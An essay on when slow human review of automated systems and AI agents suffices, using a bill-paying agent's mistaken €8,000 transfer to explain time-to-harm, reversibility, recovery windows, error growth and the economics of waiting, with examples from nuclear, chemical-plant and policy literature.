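# Reversibility and time-to-harm as conditions for slow human supervision

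## When a slow supervisor is enough

Slow supervision is human oversight of an automated system in which the supervisor notices an error, or acts on it, minutes, hours or days after the system has moved on. It is common where machines work faster than people can read, as when an engineer reviews the previous night's software changes. One claim is that slow supervision is safe only if people can catch and undo errors before they cause harm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may lose control of their machines because they act too slowly, like a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. The question now arises daily with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run code, send messages or move money.

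Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to pay its bills. At 10:00 one day, the agent submits an €8,000 invoice payment to the wrong company. The firm's bookkeeper reads the agent's log at 18:00 every day, finds the mistake and asks the bank to cancel the payment. The bank holds all the firm's transfers for 24 hours, so the money never leaves the account.

Now suppose the bank settles transfers in ten seconds. The bookkeeper reads the log at the same hour, just as carefully, and finds the same mistake, but the money has been in a stranger's account since ten in the morning.

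### Stopping an error in time

The two versions differ in their time-to-harm, which is the time from an error to the first serious harm if nobody intervenes. It is 24 hours when the bank holds the transfer and ten seconds when it does not. Time-to-harm has to be compared with the response time, which is the time the supervisor needs to detect the error, understand it, decide and act, plus the time the process takes to react. A 2022 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for estimating human error divides the human part similarly, into detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, and adds coordination when several teams work together.

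Some illustrative figures make the sum concrete. On that Tuesday, detection takes the bookkeeper 8 hours 20 minutes: eight hours pass before the evening reading begins, and the reading takes another 20 minutes. Finding the purchase order, understanding the error and deciding what to do take 30 minutes. Sending the cancellation takes 10 minutes, and the bank needs 30 more to process it. The total is 9 hours 30 minutes. Stopping works if

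detection + decision + action + process lag < time-to-harm,

where decision includes the time spent on understanding. With the hold, 9.5 hours is well under 24. Without it, the bookkeeper is more than three thousand times too slow, and no amount of practice at reading logs will close a gap of that size.

The bank takes 30 minutes to act on a cancellation, so one sent after 09:30 on Wednesday is too late to stop the held money from leaving at 10:00. That makes 09:30 the point of no return, the last moment at which the available correction can still prevent the harm. The point of no return always comes before the harm, and it can come long before if the process responds slowly to correction.

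A similar condition appears in military policy. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. Operators therefore have until the damage becomes unacceptable to intervene, and somebody has to decide beforehand what level of damage that is.

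Most of the bookkeeper's 9.5 hours is waiting, which is built into the arrangement. Engineers call this kind of arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes it as a person setting the initial conditions, monitoring, and adjusting now and then, while a computer closes the control loop by sensing and acting on its own. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the person's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. Feedback comes almost at once within monitoring, more slowly between intervening and giving new instructions, and only after a long delay between learning and planning. Someone who reads a log once a day does without the fastest of these feedback loops. Sheridan and Hennessy add that even an attentive supervisor cannot be aware of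 everything happening in the system at once, and may lack the capacity to weigh all the relevant factors even with full information. Some delay is therefore normal in supervisory control, and the practical question is how much a given process allows.

### Undoing an error afterwards

A supervisor who is too late to stop an error may still be able to reverse its effects through restoration or compensation. Restoration returns everything affected to its earlier state. Compensation offsets an effect that nobody can undo, as a refund or a published correction does. Database engineers have long made this distinction. Designers of long-running transactions paired steps with compensating steps, a pattern known since 1987 as the saga.

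Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort AI agents' actions into four classes by how far they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing outside the agent. Creating a file can be exactly reversed by deleting it. Sending an e-mail or booking a ticket cannot be exactly reversed, but the agent can send a correction or cancel the booking for a fee. They see no way to compensate, at an acceptable cost, for a settled financial transaction or for deleting unique data without a backup. They argue that once an agent has taken an action, such as sending an e-mail, better planning cannot change the action's class.

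By this scheme the ten-second transfer is irreversible from the moment it settles. That is too quick, because the answer depends on who received the money. An honest supplier will send it back, and the payment then fits Zhai and colleagues' own definition of a compensable action. The classes also lack a clock. A ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee today may be worthless next week. The missing quantity is the recovery window, the period after an action during which restoration or acceptable compensation is still possible. Undoing works if

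detection + decision + action + process lag < recovery window,

and if the loss suffered in the meantime is tolerable. An irreversible action, in these terms, is one for which neither restoration nor acceptable compensation is available.

Suppose the €8,000 went to a supplier who refunds mistaken payments for 30 days. The bookkeeper, who responds 9.5 hours after the payment, has ample time to recover it. If the refund takes a week and the firm borrows at 5 per cent a year, the delay costs about €8 in interest. Suppose instead that the money went to a fraudster who empties the account within an hour. The bookkeeper would then be at least eight and a half hours too late to recover it.

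In a third variant, the supplier is honest, but the firm had only €9,000 in the bank and owes €6,000 in wages on Wednesday. The refund comes a week later, in full and well within the window, but the staff have gone unpaid. The supervision has failed even though the time condition holds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) make the same point about agents' actions in general in *Can You Undo It?*. They argue that reversibility is separate from severity, and that an action whose harm can be compensated may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. Undoing therefore needs limits on both time and interim loss. Stopping needs only the limit on time, because a supervisor who stops the error leaves no serious loss to limit.

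### How much time to spare

The 24-hour hold is too short for a daily check to stop every wrong payment. The figures above assume a payment at 10:00, eight hours before the reading. A payment made at 18:05, just after the log for the day has closed, waits almost 24 hours for the bookkeeper to look, and then reading, deciding, cancelling and processing take another hour and a half. The response takes nearly 25.5 hours, and by then the money is gone. The same happens to every wrong payment made between 18:00 and 19:30. If the agent pays bills evenly around the clock, one payment in sixteen falls in that period. A hold must cover the longest interval between two checks plus the time needed for the work that follows, so a daily check needs a hold of more than 25.5 hours.

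Even that figure assumes the bookkeeper always takes the same time. Nuclear safety analysts treat the time a crew needs as a range of values, because crews work at different speeds. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports experiments with control-room operators in which the time that 95 per cent of responses stayed under was up to six times the median. The spread was widest for tasks under about 20 minutes, and Chang considers a factor of two a reasonable bound for long tasks. The bookkeeper's own share of the work is one hour. If a factor of two applied to that hour, the work would take two hours or more on one evening in twenty, and the hold would have to last at least 26.5 hours to cover the other nineteen. It is uncertain whether that factor applies, because the data come from trained control-room crews, and Chang notes that there is little data on tasks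 done elsewhere, even within nuclear plants.

In a 2007 report on what staff must do by hand during a fire, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if people can diagnose the need for it and carry it out in the time available. It is reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high rate of success. A successful demonstration under good conditions therefore shows only that the action is feasible. Reliability requires extra time for problems such as a locked door, a stiff valve or a first attempt that goes wrong.

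People also make mistakes with plenty of time in hand. The commission's 2022 method accordingly works with two probabilities, P<sub>c</sub> for a failure of thought or execution and P<sub>t</sub> for running out of time, and combines them as

1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>).

If the bookkeeper overlooks 5 per cent of wrong payments, and one in sixteen cannot be stopped in time, about 11 per cent get through. Holding payments for 27 hours would allow time to stop nearly all of the late ones, but would not help with those the bookkeeper overlooks. Meeting the time condition is therefore necessary for stopping an error, but does not guarantee that anyone will notice it.

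### Speed and reversibility are separate properties

How quickly a harm occurs and whether it can be reversed vary independently, so a fast harm may be repairable and a slow one permanent. The table gives examples. In each example, the supervisor checks once a day.

| | Someone can undo the harm | Nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm within minutes** | The agent blocks a customer's bank card by mistake, and the next purchase fails. A daily check is enough if a day without the card is tolerable. | The agent e-mails the firm's salary list to a customer, who reads it at once. A daily check is too late. |
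| **Harm after days or weeks** | The agent enters a wrong address in a customer's record, and a letter goes astray at the end of the month. A daily check is enough, and so is a later correction. | The agent schedules the only copy of some old records for erasure in 30 days. A daily check is enough, because the supervisor can cancel the erasure. |

The erasure matters most for the claim because it shows that a slow supervisor can be adequate even when the harm would be permanent. Stopping the erasure does not require that anybody be able to repair the harm afterwards. With the blocked card, the harm occurs long before the supervisor can act, but supervision still works because the harm is small and the block is easy to lift. Read strictly, then, the claim is too demanding, since it is enough that people can either catch an error in time or undo it with a tolerable loss in the interim.

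A rating of how hard an action is to undo therefore does not determine on its own how closely someone must watch it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates twelve classes of agent action this way. Drafts for a person to use count as fully reversible, notes in internal files as reversible, and messages to customers as hard to reverse. Blocking a card and making a trade within its cancellation window are both rated "partially reversible". Only the trade has a deadline for reversal, so a supervisor who comes back the next morning may be able to unblock the card but not cancel the trade.

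A slow supervisor can also fail when harm takes a long time to arrive. If the agent had deleted the old records outright, the firm might not have felt the loss until an auditor asked for them nine months later. The time-to-harm would be nine months, but the deletion would be irreversible immediately, so a supervisor who found the entry that same evening could do nothing. The condition for stopping assumes that some correction is still possible. In Wiener's example of a bottle factory, correction is possible, but the owner learns of the problem too late. The factory runs for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The harm built up slowly, and the owner could have stopped production on any day of those six months.

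### Arrangements the claim does not cover

The condition applies when people step in after the machine has acted, not when the machine waits for their approval. If a bookkeeper must approve each payment, the invoice can sit until the evening or until Friday, and a slow answer makes the payment late. This holds only if the machine asks before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, says that when an agent asks after it has already committed an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

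Legal writers draw a similar distinction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats review after the fact as one of several forms of oversight, and calls for real-time intervention when actions are irreversible, such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact step. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents whose actions are consequential and irreversible. Neither work proposes replacing slow supervision with approval everywhere, and approval could hardly replace it, because people cannot approve each step as agents carry out longer chains of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from this limit in its discussion of oversight. It recommends mixing approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For the firm, that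 could mean approving any e-mail with a personnel file attached before it is sent, and reviewing changes of address in the evening.

The claim also excludes automatic protection, because a device does the stopping. Sheridan and Hennessy's example is the nuclear plant, where electronics trigger the emergency coolant injection in extreme conditions and operators take the follow-up actions. A US standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives criteria for deciding whether a safety action may be left to an operator or needs an automatic system or a redesign. When a device does the stopping, it must meet the time condition. Plant engineers check it against the process safety time, defined by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, as the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. A bank filter that rejects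 any payee missing from the firm's list of suppliers would have to work within the ten seconds before settlement, which is easy for software.

Finally, a limit can keep the loss small whether or not anybody notices the error. If the agent may spend at most €500 a day, it cannot make the €8,000 payment. If wrong payments start just after the bookkeeper's evening reading, they can use up two days' allowance before the bookkeeper stops them, so the firm risks at most €1,000. The firm can then accept the loss without meeting either time condition. A limit works for harms that come in amounts, such as money spent or records changed. It does little about the salary list, because a single message is enough to do the damage.

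## What theory says about delay and irreversible choices

A wrong payment of €8,000 stays the same size until the bookkeeper finds it in the evening, but other errors grow in the meantime. Suppose 100 of a firm's customer records contain a wrong entry, and its programs keep copying it into other records, so that the number of wrong records doubles every 10 minutes. Serious harm begins at 10,000 wrong records, and the staff have a repair tool that corrects 500 a minute. If they notice the problem at 100 records, they have about 62 minutes to start the tool before the errors spread faster than it can correct them. If the number doubled every minute, they would have less than 3 minutes.

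### Errors that grow

Without any correction, the number of wrong records after t minutes is

x(t) = x<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup>,

where x<sub>0</sub> is the number when the staff notice the problem and λ is the growth rate. For a number that doubles every 10 minutes, λ is ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 0.069 per minute. New errors appear at a rate of λx a minute. The tool corrects at most u records a minute, so once it runs at full speed the number changes at the rate

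dx/dt = λx − u.

The number falls only while x is below u/λ, which here is about 7,200 records. At that count the programs create 500 new errors a minute, exactly as many as the tool removes, and above it the errors grow even under full correction. The count u/λ is therefore the point of no return. Setting x(t) equal to it and solving for t gives the time the staff have to start the tool:

T = (1/λ) ln(u / λx<sub>0</sub>).

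| The number doubles every | Point of no return | Time left to start the repair | Time-to-harm without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | none before the harm | 133 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 7,213 records | 62 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3,607 records | 26 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 minute | 721 records | 2.9 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 120 records | 2.7 seconds | 66 seconds |

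Growth is ten times faster in the fourth row than in the second, and the window is about 22 times shorter. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time, which accounts for a factor of ten. The rest is because faster growth overwhelms the tool at a lower count, leaving the staff 2.9 doublings to spare instead of 6.2. In the last row, it becomes too late to prevent the harm more than a minute before it happens.

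Equal delays can have very different effects. With a doubling time of 10 minutes, staff who start the tool at 50 minutes face 3,200 wrong records and clear them in about 8 minutes. If they start ten minutes later, they face 6,400 and need half an hour. At 62 minutes they are just too late, though they may not realise it, because the count rises only slowly at first. It reaches 10,000 about 43 minutes after they start. Using the tool this late still postpones the harm by 39 minutes, during which somebody may find a way to switch off the copying.

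Better tools help less than one might expect. Doubling the speed of the repair, or noticing the error at 50 records instead of 100, adds at most one doubling time to the window, which is one minute if the number of records doubles every minute. Slowing the copying to one doubling every two minutes helps more, lengthening the window from 2.9 minutes to 7.7.

The same equation shows how early an alarm must sound. If a supervisor needs τ minutes to respond, the alarm must sound before the count passes (u/λ)e<sup>−λτ</sup>. This threshold is about 900 records if the count doubles every 10 minutes and the supervisor needs half an hour. If the count doubles every minute, the threshold is less than one record even for a supervisor who needs only 10 minutes, so no alarm can sound early enough.

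All this depends on errors causing further errors, much as heat speeds up some chemical reactions, which then give off more heat. A misdirected e-mail has no such growth phase. If the programs instead added a steady 100 wrong records a minute, the tool would outpace them however many wrong records there were, and doubling the speed would halve the time available.

Control engineers study the general problem using reachability and viability analysis. Reachability analysis finds which states a system can reach from its current state, and therefore which states make harm unavoidable. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some available correction can keep the system within safe limits indefinitely. For the customer records, with a doubling time of 10 minutes, the kernel contains every count up to 7,213.

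Most systems have more than one variable, so no single reading is enough to tell whether there is still time to intervene. A car 50 metres from a wall, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 75 metres from 30. It can therefore stop in time only at the lower speed. If the driver takes one second to react, the car travels another 20 metres at that speed before braking, so it needs 53 metres and hits the wall. A slow response thus shrinks the set of states from which a supervisor can still prevent harm. Finding the boundary of that set requires equations for how the system changes, which engineers have for a car but seldom have for the software in an office.

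### Tight coupling

Plants and large organisations often have to be described in words rather than equations. The best-known description comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book on accidents. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the same theory, lists the features of what he calls tight coupling: processing cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or personnel. Buffers and substitutes exist only where designers provided them in advance. *Normal Accidents* (1999), a later edition of the book, treats tight coupling as dependence on time once a process has started.

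A university is loosely coupled in this sense, because its staff can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can retract or delay a mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate the failure of one part from the rest. Yet a dam is easy to understand, which is why Perrow treats coupling and complexity as separate variables. In a complex system, small failures interact in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw.

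Tight coupling shortens the time-to-harm, and complexity lengthens the response time, because people need longer to understand what is happening. Perrow's founding case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, involved both tight coupling and complexity. Four failures coincided, though the operators could have handled any one of them by itself. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. About two hours into the accident, a newcomer had the insight that, in Perrow's account, kept the whole core from melting. More than half of it still melted and the reactor was lost, but the help came early enough to prevent a large release of radioactivity.

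Perrow sees a dilemma in organising supervision. Fast, invariable processes require central decisions, because only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system, but unexpected interactions require decisions by the operators closest to them, because only they can make sense of small failures. He finds no clear way to meet both needs without redesigning the system and making it less efficient. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which proposes a different approach to safety, criticises his theory as too pessimistic about what people can do. It accepts that the difficulties are real but rejects the idea that they cannot be handled effectively.

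Perrow's own examples give that criticism some support. He reports that almost all systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. Coupling therefore depends partly on design, and a firm can loosen the coupling in its payments simply by holding them for 24 hours.

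Time can save people even when the process itself can't be corrected. Perrow compares two dam disasters. The one at Vaiont in Italy came without warning, and he puts the deaths at 3,000. At the Teton dam in the United States, nobody could save the dam in the few hours of warning, but the people below it could leave, and only a few died.

### The value of waiting

So far the question has been how late correction can start after an error. A supervisor may also have to decide whether to allow an action that nobody can undo, before it is clear whether the action is right. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave the standard analysis in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) retells a version in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, in which the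 authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or allow clear-cutting, without yet knowing what either choice is worth. Loggers can still fell the forest next year, but nobody can restore it once it is gone. Preserving it for now has extra value because the authorities remain free to use what they learn in the meantime.

Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it requires an opportunity to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Without that opportunity, delay only postpones a choice that will be just as uncertain later.

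A small example shows how much can be at stake. An action brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 20 with probability 0.3. If nobody can undo it, acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

on average. Suppose that waiting costs 1 and reveals which case holds. The decision-maker then acts only in the good case, and waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

Someone who acts at once because the average is positive gives up 5. Now suppose that the action can be undone completely at a cost of 3. Acting first and undoing the bad cases is worth

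0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1,

slightly more than waiting. If a loss of 10 lands before the undo takes effect, however, each bad case costs 13, and acting is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 13 = 3.1.

Waiting is then clearly better, even though the undo still works as well as before.

Waiting costs something every time, and undoing costs something only when the action turns out badly. If an action goes wrong with probability p, the undo costs c, the loss in the interim is L and waiting costs w, acting with an undo beats waiting when

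p(c + L) < w.

In the example, an interim loss of just over a third of a unit is enough to make checking in advance the better choice. If one action in a hundred went wrong instead of three in ten, c + L could be as high as 100 before that happened. Whether to check every action in advance therefore depends heavily on the error rate, and a firm whose agent rarely pays the wrong company may do better to let it pay and recover the mistaken payments. This comparison uses average losses, so it suits only a firm that can absorb the bad cases.

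When an action can be undone for free before it causes any loss, there is no reason to wait. Acting is then worth 7, and waiting is worth less if it has any cost. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* similarly shows that uncertainty does not affect the timing of an investment that a company can fully reverse.

An undo is worth little, though, if nobody notices the errors. Suppose the supervisor notices a bad case in time with probability d, and undoing it reduces the loss from 20 to 3. Acting is then worth 1 + 5.1d, or 3.55 when the supervisor notices half the bad cases. Waiting is worth 6 if the reviewer always learns the truth, and acting exceeds that only when d is above 98 per cent. A reviewer who overlooks half the bad cases beforehand gets only 3 from waiting. If errors are as likely to be noticed before the action as after it, acting with an undo is worth more than waiting.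 Poor detection counts against undo specifically when errors are harder to see after the action than before it. For example, a reviewer can read a record before it is deleted but may never notice afterwards that it is missing.

Other errors become visible only after someone acts. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assume what he calls independent learning, in which information about the consequences arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. That assumption is often reasonable for a forest, but a firm that wants to know whether customers understand a new invoice may learn nothing until it sends some. If waiting teaches nothing in the example above, it only reduces the gamble's value from 1 to zero. A trial that the firm can undo is then the best choice, provided that little harm occurs before the firm undoes it.

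The example also gives everything a monetary price, including reversal. Sunstein argues that when environmentalists call a loss irreversible, they often mean that something unique is lost, such as a species, which people do not value on the same scale as money. He also observes that reversibility may be a continuum, since people can restore many damaged areas at some cost. The same difficulty arises in attempts to measure reversibility for AI agents. Both points affect what counts as acceptable compensation. A refund with interest makes up for a late payment, but it is not obvious that any sum makes up for erasing someone's only family photographs, even if a court could set an exact figure.

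### When waiting also does harm

In the example, waiting cost only 1 and everything else stayed the same, but other things often change during a delay. Sunstein observes that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, its oil is not available during those five years. He argues that waiting to learn makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime.

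Climate policy shows how the same theory can support opposite advice. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows exactly how bad the damage will be. But money invested in cutting emissions is also hard to recover, which is a reason to wait. The choice depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. Sunstein judges that the losses from climate change justify accepting those from greater investment in emission cuts. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he argues more generally that a rule requiring precautions against every risk would forbid every possible step, including doing nothing.

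The reply is that the risks on each side are seldom equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post from an advocacy group, accepts that offshore oil and nuclear power both carry serious risks. But it argues that in a choice between offshore oil and saving energy, oil risks catastrophe and saving energy carries no appreciable risk. The claim about energy is debatable, but the reply is sound as far as it goes. Even when delay causes harm, a decision still has to compare that harm with the irreversible loss.

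Waiting can be better or worse than acting immediately, depending on how much the delay reduces the gain. If the gain shrinks from 10 to 5 while the decision-maker waits, waiting is worth 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5, less than the 3.1 from acting and accepting a loss of 10 before each undo. Delaying a payment to a supplier by a day usually does almost no harm, but waiting a day to block a stolen bank card gives up most of the benefit. A customer whose card is blocked by mistake can have it back the next day, so a rule that always favours waiting would be wrong for stolen cards.

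The problem is most acute for the customer records, because the errors multiply while staff wait to learn more. Staff who are unsure whether the 100 suspicious entries are errors have perhaps half an hour to investigate if the number doubles every 10 minutes. They cannot wait for certainty, because after 62 minutes they can no longer correct the errors. If they can first switch off the copying, they can take as long as they like. A pause gives people time to think only if the paused state is safe, as it is for a held payment but not for an aircraft in flight.

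### Choices of degree

The argument for waiting is strongest when the choice is all or nothing. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that argument for a decision-maker who either commits irreversibly now or keeps both options open. Better information later can only raise the value of waiting, and it cannot improve the value of committing, because after that no decision remains for it to influence. So anyone who would wait when expecting poor information would also wait when expecting better information.

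The result still holds for some choices about how much to do. In one of Epstein's models, a planner decides how much farmland to pave over for highways, which cannot be turned back into farmland. The more the planner expects to learn before the next decision, the less it should pave now. In this model, information affects the first decision only if it could change the second. If the planner would leave the remaining farmland alone after either of two findings, being able to tell them apart is no reason to pave less now. By the same reasoning, a firm gains nothing by delaying a payment to wait for a report that could not change its decision.

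The effect can reverse in a different model. A person divides wealth between spending now and saving for two later periods, and will learn something about the return on savings before the second decision. Spending is irreversible, since spent money cannot be saved later. The prospect of better information gives the person a reason to save more, so as to have more money to use it on, but it also makes them less worried about the future, so they can afford to spend more now. Epstein shows that the outcome depends on relative risk aversion, a number α that measures how strongly someone dislikes risks to a given share of their wealth. Better information increases saving if α is below 1, reduces it if α is above 1, and makes no difference if α is exactly 1.

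Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) later found a similar threshold for precaution. They studied a product that may cause future harm if consumed, while science gradually reveals how much. They found that the expected progress of science justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Prudence here measures how strongly people increase their saving when their future becomes riskier. For the preferences in Epstein's savings model, prudence at wealth W is (1 + α)/W and absolute risk aversion is α/W, so the condition becomes α < 1, the same as Epstein's. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions quite restrictive but plausible.

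*The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) uses analytical and numerical results to defend the irreversibility effect, arguing that it holds more widely than economists had recognised. The effect still fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods (high α in Epstein's model). *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to those who have more flexibility.

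These results apply differently to two kinds of decision in slow supervision. Letting an agent erase the only copy of a file is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case, where the prospect of learning more favours waiting. Setting the agent's daily spending allowance is a choice of degree. The prospect of better information next month may favour a smaller allowance today, but the theory does not guarantee it.

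### Decisions that people can correct

Economists usually assume that the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and give them probabilities. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought this was impossible for new technologies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma: people can easily change a technology when it is new, but by the time they know what harm it does, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee its effects on air quality. By the time those effects were clear, so much else depended on cars that they were hard to change.

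Collingridge did not trust prediction, so he advised people to choose decisions they could correct. By his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little harm while it lasts, people can remove it quickly, and the remedy is cheap. These conditions correspond closely to detection, interim loss, response time and the cost of the undo in the time condition and the worked example. Collingridge was concerned with whole industries over years, but the conditions apply equally well to a bookkeeper with an evening log. Because a decision must meet all four, a good undo button cannot make up for poor monitoring, or the reverse.

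Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features that Collingridge identified as making a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He traced them in cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. These features may make a technology cheaper to run while making every mistake more expensive. He recommended many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs where nobody can predict the cost of a remedy.

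Other obstacles are political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later restatement of the dilemma, attributes the loss of control to groups that have formed around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. The same problem can arise on a small scale in a firm that lets an agent pay its bills. The bookkeeper may be able to cancel each wrong payment, but the decision to use the agent becomes harder to reverse each year, as staff who knew the old procedure leave and other software comes to rely on the new one.

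Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Even though mistakes are inevitable, they may be too rare or trivial to justify an expensive way of correcting them. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be equally or more reasonable. Croy also disputes Collingridge's advice to keep options open, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and the advice should depend on how many desirable options remain.

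Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without predicting how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy's objection is more convincing, because p(c + L) < w cannot be evaluated without some idea of how often errors happen and what they cost. The objection is much weaker when an action recurs, however. A firm that makes 500 payments a month can count how many go wrong and what each costs to recover, whereas nobody in 1908 could count the mistakes of the motor industry. Croy accepts that prediction improves gradually, and proposes that developers include some correctable options among those they pursue while their knowledge is poor. For one-off actions, or errors so rare that nobody has yet seen one, the firm is closer to the position of someone trying to predict the motor industry's mistakes in 1908.

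Collingridge also left open whose losses count. Genus and Stirling note that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand or ensure they have influence. The same question arises whenever a supervisor accepts an interim loss as tolerable. For example, the firm's owner decides how often somebody reads the log, but the staff may bear the cost of a late refund.

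## How chemical plants calculate the time available to operators

Chemical plant designers can foresee more than Collingridge's planners could. They know the pressure each vessel can safely hold and can calculate how quickly a blocked pipe would bring it to that pressure, so they can work out in advance whether an operator will have time to respond to an alarm. If not, the plant needs an automatic shutdown or a different design.

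### From the alarm to the limit

The calculation starts from one hazardous event, such as a vessel bursting. The engineer picks the measurable quantity most closely tied to that event, finds the value at which the event happens, and notes the value that sets off the alarm. The last ingredient is the speed at which the quantity moves from one value to the other after a fault. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe how the engineering firm Amec Foster Wheeler combines these figures:

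time available = (limit − alarm point) / rate of change.

The limit is often uncertain because nobody knows exactly when a particular vessel will fail. Akintoye and Harrow use the equipment's design limit instead, which is cautious, since a sound vessel should survive a little more than its rated pressure. The rate comes from the flow of material or energy. For a tank's level, for example, it depends on the tank's shape and how fast liquid flows out.

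Their example is a column in a xylene plant that separates a mixture of hydrocarbons by boiling it. The column normally runs at 0.6 barg, meaning 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. The alarm sounds at 0.9 barg, and the design limit is 5.3 barg. If a valve at the top closes by mistake, the vapour cannot leave and the pressure rises. Assume, purely for illustration, that it rises by 0.5 bar a minute. The operators then have

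(5.3 − 0.9) / 0.5 = 8.8 minutes.

This is only a first estimate, because the rate seldom stays constant. If it doubled halfway to the limit, the time would fall to 6.6 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow check each result with a dynamic simulation, a computer model of how pressures, temperatures and flows change over time. They let the simulated plant settle into normal running, close the valve, and measure the time between the alarm and the limit. They do the same for two other faults in the same unit.

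| Fault | Normal value | Alarm | Limit | Most time an earlier alarm could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valve closes at the top of the column | 0.6 barg | 0.9 barg | 5.3 barg | 7% |
| Gas reaches a compressor without being chilled | 62 °C | 80 °C | 120 °C | 45% |
| The feed stops and the level sensor fails | 33% full | 20% full | 5% full | 87% |

All three times were well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's alarm guide recommends as a minimum for a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms were "demonstrably not effective" as independent protection layers, so the designers could not count on the operator to prevent these accidents. The alarms were still useful, and Akintoye and Harrow combined the calculated times with the severity of each event to decide how prominently the alarms should appear among the others.

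Moving the alarm would not have saved the operator's role in the first case. The last column of the table gives the time gained by setting the alarm at the normal value, if the rate is steady. Such an alarm would ring all day and would lengthen the time available in the first case by only 7 per cent. The pressure would have to rise by no more than 0.22 bar a minute for the operators to have 20 minutes, and only a change to the plant itself could slow the rise.

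### When the clock starts

Akintoye and Harrow measure the available time from the alarm, but the definition they quote starts from the failure, which can be much earlier. That definition comes from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, and EEMUA uses essentially the same one.

Ed Marszal, a member of the committee that maintains the standard, explained the problem in a January 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. In his example, the pump that supplies coolant to a reactor fails. The coolant keeps moving for a while, and the reactor then warms up within its normal range before it reaches the temperature that triggers the safety system. The sensor registers that temperature late, because the metal sleeve around it has to warm up first.

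Suppose the coolant keeps flowing for one minute after the pump fails, the reactor takes nine more to reach the trigger temperature, and the sensor lags by another minute. The vessel bursts 20 minutes after the pump failed. The process safety time is 20 minutes, but the alarm sounds after 11, which leaves the operator nine. An engineer who compared the operator's 12-minute response to the alarm with the full 20 minutes would see eight minutes to spare, but the operator would finish three minutes after the vessel burst.

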